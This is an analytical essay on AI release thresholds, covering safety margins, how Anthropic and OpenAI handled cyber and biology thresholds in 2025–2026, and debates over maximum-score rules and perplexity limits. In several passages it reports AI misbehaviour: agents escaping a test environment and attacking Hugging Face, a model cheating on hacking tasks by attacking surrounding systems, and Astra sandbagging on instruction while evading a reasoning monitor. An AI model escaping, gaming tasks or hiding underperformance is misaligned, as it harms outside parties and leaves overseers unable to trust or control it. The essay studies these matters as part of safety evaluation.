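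### Acting before the threshold

Because most of these errors make a model look weaker than it is, a developer that waits for the score to reach the level of concern will usually act too late. The usual remedy is a safety margin. The developer acts at a lower score, called the trigger, set far enough below the level of concern to cover measurement error and the progress it expects before the next test. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires something similar. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers must quantify the margin and take account of gaps in their earlier evaluations.

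For a successor to Larch, the developer might build a harder range, with active defenders, and decide that a model that gets through it half the time would be unacceptable to offer the public. Suppose the developer tests every three months, and updates and better tools have added about five percentage points a month to its past models' success rates. It would then allow 15 points for progress, so the model would have to score below 35 per cent today to stay below 50 per cent until the next test.

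The developer then allows for chance. It plans 40 attempts and wants to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 35 per cent. A model with a true rate of exactly 35 per cent would succeed eight times or fewer in only 3 per cent of such tests, but nine times or fewer in 6 per cent. The developer can therefore accept at most eight successes, and the trigger is nine, or 22.5 per cent. The total margin is 27.5 percentage points, of which 15 cover progress and 12.5 cover chance.

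Without a margin, the developer would act only at 20 or more successes in 40. A model that had already reached the level of concern would have a 44 per cent chance of scoring below 20.

The margin causes false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would reach only 35 per cent by the next test, yet it has a 41 per cent chance of reaching the trigger today. The developer can reduce false alarms by making more attempts. With 160 attempts, it can raise the trigger to 46 successes, or almost 29 per cent, and keep the same confidence.

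| True success rate today | Chance of reaching the trigger, 40 attempts | Chance of reaching the trigger, 160 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | Almost 0 |
| 20% | 41% | Under 1% |
| 30% | 89% | 66% |
| 35% | 97% | 96% |

At Zero Energy's prices, the 120 extra attempts would cost about $20,000, far less than delaying a major release. Most of the remaining false alarms come from models close to 35 per cent, where a second look is most likely to be worthwhile.

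The allowance for progress is harder to get right, and running more attempts doesn't improve it. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models were well ahead of that trend. Suppose a developer tests every six months and worries about models that can do 10-hour tasks. It should act when a model can do 5.9-hour tasks if the doubling time is 8 months, or 4.1-hour tasks if it is 4.7 months, so a margin set in November would have been too small by spring.

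No margin can properly account for a model underperforming on purpose, because nobody knows how much this lowers the score. The same is true of a poor test set-up, unless the developer has tested at several budgets and can estimate how much a larger budget would raise the score.

The width of the margin should depend on what happens when a score reaches the trigger. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to examine too many models, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an extra round of tests. But Gekker and colleagues point out that a test that is too strict can restrict useful models needlessly, and that people may have stopped trusting it by the time a real danger appears. A 41 per cent chance of a false alarm is tolerable if the trigger leads only to more testing, but if it blocks the release, the developer should run the 160 attempts.

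## What has happened when models reached a threshold?

When Anthropic and OpenAI each first acted on a biological threshold, neither knew whether its model had reached it. After its uplift trial, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower biological threshold, so it added safeguards as a precaution when it released the model to the public in May 2025. It tightened the security of the weights and used filters to block what it later called "a narrow selection of bioweapons-related queries".

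OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5 that August. It classed the model as High and released it to the public with extra monitoring, although it had no definite evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company began preparing in June, when its models were approaching the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

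More than a year after GPT-5, OpenAI still classed GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model, as High only as a precaution, and said that further laboratory trials might change the classification. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a score that the company treats as a warning. Astra exceeded the warning score on three of them. On one of those three, a set of 60 questions about know-how that people rarely write down, it got only 63 per cent right, against a warning score of 80. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer so that it doesn't mistake caution for ignorance. That raised the score to 90 per cent.

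In 2025, developers who were unsure whether a model had reached a biological weapons threshold could add safeguards with fairly little disruption. Few customers ask about biological weapons, so a narrow filter rarely affects them. Filtering cybersecurity requests is harder because an attacker and an engineer defending a network may ask for exactly the same thing.

### Two answers in April 2026

OpenAI released its first model classed as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and gave GPT-5.5 the same classification in April. It offered GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, and ran a separate programme for vetted security professionals whose work the safeguards would otherwise block.

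Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced the same month, did better than GPT-5.5 on AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders and makers of critical software, under Project Glasswing. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, the partners included Apple and NVIDIA, and the project aimed to strengthen their software against AI attacks.

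So the company without a threshold imposed the tighter restriction, releasing its model only to a short list of partners while the other company released its model to the public. The small gap between the two models in AISI's first results hardly explains this difference.

The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had previously thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic explained that it had since built better ones.

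Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners without the cyber safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for dangerous requests. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic was no longer certain that a narrow biology filter was enough, so Fable 5's filter was much broader than the one on Opus 4 and diverted most biology questions.

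The evidence for these safeguards was good but incomplete. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for a bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets past the safeguards whatever the request. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic went ahead with the release. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch attackers before they use one widely.

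Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls against leading AI models. None of the companies has withdrawn a released model from the public in this way because of its own thresholds.

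### Astra reaches Critical

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, its upper cyber threshold. Earlier that summer, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

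On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before after a few days of testing. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, strengthened the protection of the weights, and began to monitor all of Astra's tool use. OpenAI had already stopped some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks following the attack on Hugging Face. It did not restart its large training run until 28 August. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it covered.

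By 1 September the company had decided that Astra met the threshold. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code into working attacks. This was the most impressive-looking result but the weakest evidence, because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to break in.

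OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and in the process it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

The best evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, but were not allowed to offer it any ideas. Working with up to 64 copies of itself, Astra broke out of a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

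One of OpenAI's two routes to Critical requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the company described only two such targets in detail. Irregular, which tested Astra separately, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. One of Astra's attacks let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used cloud database, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical when it could have used these results to argue for High, which is some evidence that the company took its threshold seriously.

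### What users of Astra were allowed to do

OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first and planned to widen access to vetted defenders later under a programme called Daybreak Blue.

When asked to write a working demonstration of an attack, the public version of Astra completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92 per cent. On simulated attacks like those companies commission to test their own defences, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a broader set of cyber requests, many of which went beyond the programme's purpose.

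These figures cover direct requests, but an attacker would try a jailbreak. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides the model's own training to refuse, the system has further safeguards, including monitors that read the conversation and block dangerous answers. Four private firms attacked the whole system and found no jailbreak that OpenAI considered serious. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that drew out help with writing attacks, and the company says it has dealt with them.

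Astra might also do harm without a malicious user, as the model that attacked Hugging Face had done. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol hacking tasks that were extremely hard or impossible, and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught it less than 11 per cent of the time, although it caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. This does not affect the cyber finding, but it weakens OpenAI's conclusions that Astra was below the upper biological threshold and the threshold for AI that improves itself, because both rest on low scores. There is no sign that Astra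 underperformed on those tests without being told to, but OpenAI's monitors might have missed it.

AISI studied how far Astra could evade such monitoring, but had too little time to finish its tests on longer tasks that use tools. OpenAI reported this gap in the document announcing the release.

OpenAI's rule about halting development of a Critical model never led to a full halt. In August the model was only possibly Critical, so the company paused just part of the work. When it confirmed the level on 1 September, it announced in the same statement that the safeguards were already good enough for release.

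### The framework under revision

On 18 August, between the first warning about Astra and the model's release, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the change as a rewrite. OpenAI wants the new version to combine monitoring, security and work on the model's behaviour across both training and release.

The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, long before anyone had to decide about a launch. The 2025 version mainly requires safeguards for a model at High before release and large-scale internal use, so a model could escape during testing before they took effect.

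OpenAI judged Astra by the old wording of its policy, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published the new version. The changes it has announced so far add requirements and remove none. It is still reasonable to be suspicious when a company revises its policy just as a model first reaches the top level, and the suspicion would be justified if the new text raised the Critical threshold or made it easier to call safeguards sufficient.

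### Looser filters on a stronger model

Fable 5's safeguards blocked about 85 per cent fewer biology requests after Anthropic relaxed them in August, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, but it still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

In November the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are again one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Fable still blocks requests for attack code and most biology research, and passes them to weaker models. But early tests recorded about 60 per cent fewer cyber blocks and about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks than with version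 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That may well be true, but a drop in blocked requests isn't enough to confirm it. The number would fall if the classifier blocked fewer harmless requests and just as many dangerous ones, but also if it had become worse at catching dangerous requests. Checking the claim requires knowing the share of real attacks that get through.

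Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software flaws in Anthropic's test, and Mozilla said that the model produced roughly twice the results of version 5.1 when searching Firefox. Both 5.2 models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Did the thresholds work?

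| Model | What the company found | How it released the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out the lower biological threshold | To the public, with a narrow filter |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | High for biology, as a precaution | To the public, with extra monitoring |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | High for cyber | To the public, with fewer limits for vetted users |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No cyber threshold to apply | To selected partners only |
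| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical for cyber | To the public, with advanced cyber work for testers and vetted users |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | No cyber threshold to apply | Fable to the public, Mythos to vetted organisations |

In the cases that had a threshold, reaching it changed the safeguards, the release date or what different users could do. It did not permanently keep any of these models from the public. The list may be biased, because a company that quietly abandoned a dangerous model would have had no launch at which to report it.

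These cases are compatible with the view that the thresholds worked. OpenAI had promised to withhold a High or Critical model only until its safeguards were good enough, and in August it delayed valuable training and used a great deal of computing power for monitoring. Both companies also accepted some annoyance to their customers, and OpenAI launched Astra in a way that a company concerned only with sales would not have. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

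Sceptics can point to how quickly the companies released their models. Anthropic went from sharing a model with a handful of partners to releasing one publicly in about two months, and OpenAI launched its model publicly less than four weeks after its first warning. AISI had not finished its work on either model when they came out. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, as part of streamlining before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI denies this and says that the work continues under its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither side disputes that separate leaders now handle biology and cyber.

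The companies' speed does not prove that they gave way to commercial pressure. Anthropic openly wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, and it accepted overly broad filters to do so. This was a real concession to safety, although the company began narrowing the biology filter within two months.

Neither company said in advance how good its safeguards had to be. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the jailbreak requests, but OpenAI never named a figure that would have delayed the launch. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected in 2025 that the policy's sections on safeguards did not specify any level of assurance, and concluded that it was not much of a commitment. The companies mostly kept the promises they had written down, so the first reading is correct but incomplete. A company could have published the same statement whether it honestly found its safeguards adequate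 or needed them to be adequate by September. If OpenAI had set a maximum jailbreak success rate before testing Astra, outsiders would have had a way to tell which was the case.

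## Should one maximum score decide release?

A company that fixes its release rule before testing a model has much less to argue about in launch week. The simplest such rule is a maximum-score rule, which blocks release if the model's highest dangerous-capability score exceeds a fixed limit. The closest published policy is xAI's limit of one restricted question in twenty.

### Two senses of "maximum"

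"Maximum" can mean the highest score a model may have and still go on sale, or the highest of several results, whether from different tests or from repeated attempts at one test. The rule uses the word both ways, and a company that confuses the two can reach conflicting answers about whether a model passes. GPT-5.5 averaged 22 of the 32 steps on AISI's range The Last Ones but completed all 32 in two of its ten attempts. If the limit were 24 steps, it would pass on its average and fail on its best run. The best run is the better guide to what an attacker could achieve, but extra attempts can only raise the best score, so whoever writes the rule also has to set the number of attempts.

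Combining tests takes one more step, because a cyber score and a biology score have different ceilings. The tester divides each score by its own limit and looks at the largest of the resulting ratios:

release only if the largest value of (score ÷ limit) is no more than 1

Suppose Larch's developer tests its next model and gets these results.

| Test | Score | Limit | Score ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
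| Cyber | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Biology | 0.66 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Average of the ratios | | | 0.95 |
| Largest ratio | | | 1.10 |

Under the maximum-score rule, the model's biology score is enough to block its release. Averaging the scores would have allowed release, because the model's modest hacking score would have offset its high biology score.

Dividing each score by its limit is only a convenience. The largest ratio exceeds 1 exactly when at least one score exceeds its limit, so the rule is equivalent to setting a separate limit for each score, with the same penalty for exceeding any of them.

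### The case for a blunt rule

Anyone who has the scores and the limits can work out the verdict with simple arithmetic. That matters most when a launch is close, because the staff then know what they stand to lose from a failure, as Larch's developer did when it settled on three successes in twenty.

A maximum score also helps outsiders, because they can repeat the test and show that a company broke its rule, while it is very hard to show that a company's judgement was insincere. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports a similar argument from supporters of a shared limit on AI development, who expect a measurable threshold to be easier to compare and enforce than vague promises.

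Using the largest ratio instead of the average also fits how harm happens, because being poor at hacking doesn't make a model less useful to someone who wants to make a pathogen. Averages can hide a lot even within one subject, as they did when the Shanghai laboratory averaged o4-mini's two biology results.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, proposes that American law require every developer of a leading model to submit it for vetting, and prohibit its public release if it fails. Carmakers and drug companies already work under similar rules. AI companies in the United States take part in vetting voluntarily, so they can withdraw at any time.

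Sexton's best evidence is the export-control order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The government issued it without a systematic evaluation or any finding that Fable was riskier than other models. Another company had found a jailbreak and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety tests. Sexton considers GPT-5.5 similarly capable and asks whether a phone call about a jailbreak of that model would have led to the same order. When the government lifted the controls, it did not explain what had made the model safe.

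A published limit would fix much of this, because both models would have been held to the same number. But Sexton doesn't propose one. In the memo, Sexton calls for a holistic review of whether a model is safe to release and for early access for people who defend critical infrastructure. Sexton also wants decisions to block a release to expire, and wants officials to be able to reverse them. The memo describes a finding of safety as "an assessment, not a scientific fact". So one can accept the whole argument for a mandatory veto and still think it shouldn't be based on a score.

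### Safeguards and defenders

The most obvious complaint about the rule is that it doesn't account for how the model will be released. A model gets the same score whether the developer plans to publish its weights or serve it to a few vetted banks, but in the cyber calculation by Anterola and colleagues, publishing the weights added more than 400 times as much harm as serving the banks.

It is better to keep testing the model without its safeguards and to set a different limit for each release condition, highest for vetted customers, lower for the public and lowest for downloadable weights. Whoever sets these limits has to assume something about how well filters and identity checks work, but would write that assumption down before the launch. A supporter of the rule could respond by testing the finished product, safeguards included, but a knowledgeable model could then pass by refusing, as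 it can with xAI's limit, and a single new jailbreak would make the score worthless. If nobody can yet validate safeguards before release, as Bengio and colleagues found, ignoring them is at least cautious.

A cap on hacking skill also keeps the model from people who repair software. OpenAI's specialised model found 81 serious flaws in Firefox, and a company following a strict cap could not have offered Mozilla that help. A developer could instead cap only public release and give vetted defenders access first, as Sexton recommends. However, a lot of important software depends on volunteers who have no security department to apply for access, so they would have to wait. Public release would avoid that wait but also give attackers the same tool on the same day.

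### Playing to the test

A maximum score is also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. A developer that needs a score below 0.60 could train the model to do badly on that kind of question, or spend two weeks on elicitation when two months would have revealed more capability. It could also stop testing once it had a result it liked.

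Some ways of staying under the limit make the model safer, even if they game the rule in a sense. For example, a developer might leave dangerous biology out of the training data.

Incentives can affect honest staff too. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's older policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached the next threshold. Doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic gave this as a justification for changing the policy. A maximum-score rule strengthens this incentive because the only penalty it can impose is the largest one.

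The remedy is to have outsiders choose the tasks, keep them secret and do the elicitation, while the limits stay public. This makes the rule less open, which was part of its appeal, since readers can no longer repeat the test themselves. It is still better than relying on prose, because an author can slant a written argument towards the desired conclusion far more easily than a developer can manipulate the score on a test it has never seen.

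### Do unlike tests need a common scale?

A ratio of 1.10 in biology and a ratio of 1.10 in cyber need not be equally bad, because most test scores only rank models. If one model scores 66 per cent and another scores 60, the first is probably better at the task, but the six points could be a trivial improvement or the difference between a failed weapon and a working one.

A serious objection to averaging is that the decision can depend on whether the developer counts successes or failures. Suppose the developer in the example had counted failures. Its cyber limit of 0.25 would become a minimum failure rate of 0.75, and the model's failure rate is 0.80. For biology, the minimum would be 0.40, and the model's rate is 0.34. Dividing each minimum by the model's rate gives 0.94 for cyber and 1.18 for biology, with an average of 1.06. This average blocks the model, even though the same model passed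 when the developer counted successes.

Relabelling the scale doesn't change the maximum-score rule's verdict, because the rule depends only on whether each score is on the wrong side of its own limit. So this objection, which people often raise against single numbers, doesn't apply to the rule. It does apply to anyone who treats the ratio of a score to its limit as more than a yes or a no, for example by calling the model "10 per cent too dangerous". Setting the limits is still hard, and it matters because a strict biology limit next to a lax cyber one would hold the two dangers to different standards.

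One way to put unlike tasks on a single scale is to rank them by how long they take a person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR did this with three sets of tasks, from chores of a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours. But the resulting figures can be very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. More importantly, time measures difficulty and not harm, so a day's work on a tax return would get the same score as a day's work on a pathogen.

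### False alarms add up

Suppose a safe model has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the limit on any one test through bad luck. With ten independent tests, its chance of exceeding at least one limit is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Each added test can raise the largest ratio but never lower it. The developer that tests most thoroughly is therefore the most likely to block its own model, which gives companies an incentive to run fewer tests.

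The 40 per cent is probably too high for real tests, because they overlap. A model that does well on one set of biology questions tends to do well on the next, so the errors partly coincide. The developer can also reduce false alarms by requiring a second, fresh test before a failure counts. The probability of two unlucky results in a row is 0.25 per cent for one test and about 2.5 per cent across ten. However, this rule misses more dangerous models. If a single test would expose a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time, two in a row would do so 81 per cent of the time. Retesting also doesn't correct a faulty test, which will be wrong in the same direction both times.

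The rule has to name every test in advance so that the developer can't drop awkward ones. Such a list is easy to write, but it will cover only the dangers its writers had thought of.

### One number for intelligence

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit to address that gap on 22 November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should track one general measure of model capability and agree not to exceed certain values of it until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. The limit would apply to development, so it would take effect well before any release decision.

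The measure is perplexity. A language model works through a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Testers take a text that the model has not seen, note the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms over all n tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

If a model gave probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 per cent to three correct tokens, its log-perplexity would be 0.77. Its perplexity would be e raised to that power, or about 2.2, which means the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions, so a limit on capability here is a minimum score rather than a maximum. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because they measure it after pretraining, the long first stage in which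 a model learns to predict text.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, which is the company's own code, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models for over a year. The change in score looks small. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the later model.

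Pachocki argues that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. A test for a particular danger can exist only after someone has imagined that danger, but a general measure might give a warning even if nobody has.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the measure would be perplexity in combination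 with other evaluations. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", in a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

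The most damaging problem is that loss measures only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, and this can make it far more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index of finished models' general capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

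| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked the release of GPT-4.5 but allowed the release of o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at almost identical losses.

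Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, noticed a starker example in OpenAI's graph. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he points out that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also score about the same. A perplexity limit strict enough to catch GPT-5.5, which can complete The Last Ones, would also have caught GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025 and which had nothing like GPT-5.5's hacking skills.

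The other two drawbacks Kaplan raises concern how companies would behave under a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones helped cause some recent incidents.

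Pachocki had already acknowledged some of this, writing that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. He also listed three further problems. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. A perplexity score does not correspond to any task that people care about. And nobody knows the lowest achievable score, near which tiny improvements might correspond to large leaps in ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief is also worried about comparing companies.

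The two companies disagree less than a headline might suggest. Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, and Kaplan would keep it as one of several measures. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists the others as the finished model's capability, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures.

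Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, says that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A very low loss is a good reason to investigate a model, because it is probably at least as capable as earlier models with a similar loss. But clearing a model for release requires an upper bound on what it can do, and a high loss doesn't provide one. Perplexity can therefore serve as a warning, but not as the ceiling in a maximum-score rule.

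Training compute, an older candidate for a single measure, has become less useful in the same way. California's SB 53 uses a figure of 10²⁶ training operations to define a frontier model, but Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the state of the art.

If companies adopted OpenAI's proposal, the historic part would be their agreement rather than the metric. The proposal still lacks the terms that would make it binding. Diario TI notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

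### What could replace the rule?

Four looser arrangements keep some of the benefits of fixed scores. They would treat the model from the start of this section, with its ratios of 0.80 for cyber and 1.10 for biology, quite differently.

| Arrangement | What would happen to the model |
|---|---|
| Maximum-score rule | The company does not release it |
| Separate threshold for each domain | The company strengthens its biology safeguards, then releases it |
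| Score that triggers a review | Reviewers study the biology result and decide |
| Access levels tied to scores | Vetted customers get it, and the public gets a version without most biology |
| Written argument | The company explains why it considers the risk acceptable, and decides |

Separate thresholds use the same limits as the maximum-score rule, but each has its own consequence. OpenAI's policy works this way, which makes sense because a biology filter doesn't prevent hacking. Astra's release exposed a weakness in this approach. Reaching a threshold starts a negotiation over the safeguard unless the company has also said how good that safeguard must be.

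If a score only triggers a review, a false alarm takes up just a few weeks of experts' time. The review's value depends on the reviewers, and it may be of little use if they work for the company and the launch date has been set.

Access levels keep more of the maximum-score rule's firmness. Larch's developer might decide in advance to release a model to the public if it scores up to 0.25 on cyber, release it only to vetted customers if it scores up to 0.60, and keep it inside the company if it scores higher. Defenders then keep their access. The company also has less motive to manipulate the score, because it could still sell a model that scored just over the public limit to vetted customers. But people can dispute two limits instead of one, and the arrangement depends on the quality of the vetting.

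A written argument is the approach furthest from a fixed score, and Anthropic has moved towards it. Its earlier policies set capability levels and the safeguards each required, and promised a pause if the company couldn't provide them in time. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the pause and turned some of the stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now recommends that developers whose models reach certain capability thresholds give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but it hasn't committed to doing this itself regardless of what its competitors do. It did commit to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall risk from its models and explains Anthropic's reasons for going ahead.

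An argument can include what a score leaves out, such as safeguards, release conditions and dangers that no test covers. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it removed the promise to pause, but later viewed it more favourably. They had never thought a pause very likely, and the old policy's exception for less careful competitors already made the promise conditional. They prefer a company that is honest about its constraints to one that retains a promise it won't honour. They also value that the reports cover models only Anthropic's staff can use.

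Mowshowitz is much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that if a company only has to "make a self-convincing safety case, well, you can always do that", provided it matters enough to the company. The old levels were meant to make Anthropic either keep its promises, however much it had to give up, or admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy, Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument. Readers who are comfortable with that might consider whether they would trust OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI to do the same. Mowshowitz acknowledges that a government with a veto over releases could use it as leverage for other purposes, but he wants more concrete requirements until there is a process that people can trust.

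He is right that an argument judged by its author is hardly a constraint. Williams and Freund make a similar complaint, that Anthropic will be grading its own homework. But the policy's history is also a problem for supporters of hard limits, because Anthropic had something close to a fixed trigger and removed it when following it began to look burdensome. A maximum-score rule in a company's own policy would be just as easy to remove. Such a rule is hard to renegotiate only if someone other than the developer has the power to change it.

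### Where a hard cap does best

The case for a hard cap is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because most of the objections are then weaker. The developer can't rely on filters or account suspensions, so a score from the bare model reflects the capabilities attackers will have. The developer also can't vet users, so it can't give the model to defenders alone. Mowshowitz doubts that an open-weight model could ever satisfy even Anthropic's "strong argument" standard for biological weapons.

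Publication is also irreversible. Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous model, C the cost of blocking a safe one, and p the chance that the model is dangerous. Blocking has the lower expected cost when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, or in other words when

p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose that blocking a safe model would cost $1 billion. If the developer hosts the model itself, it can withdraw the model once misuse becomes clear, and the harm from a dangerous model might stop at $4 billion. The developer should then block the model if the chance that it is dangerous is above 20 per cent. If the weights are public, the harm continues for years and might reach $99 billion, so the developer should block the model if that chance is above 1 per cent. These figures are invented, but the threshold should be lower for public weights because the developer can't recall them, while it can still release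 a withheld model later.

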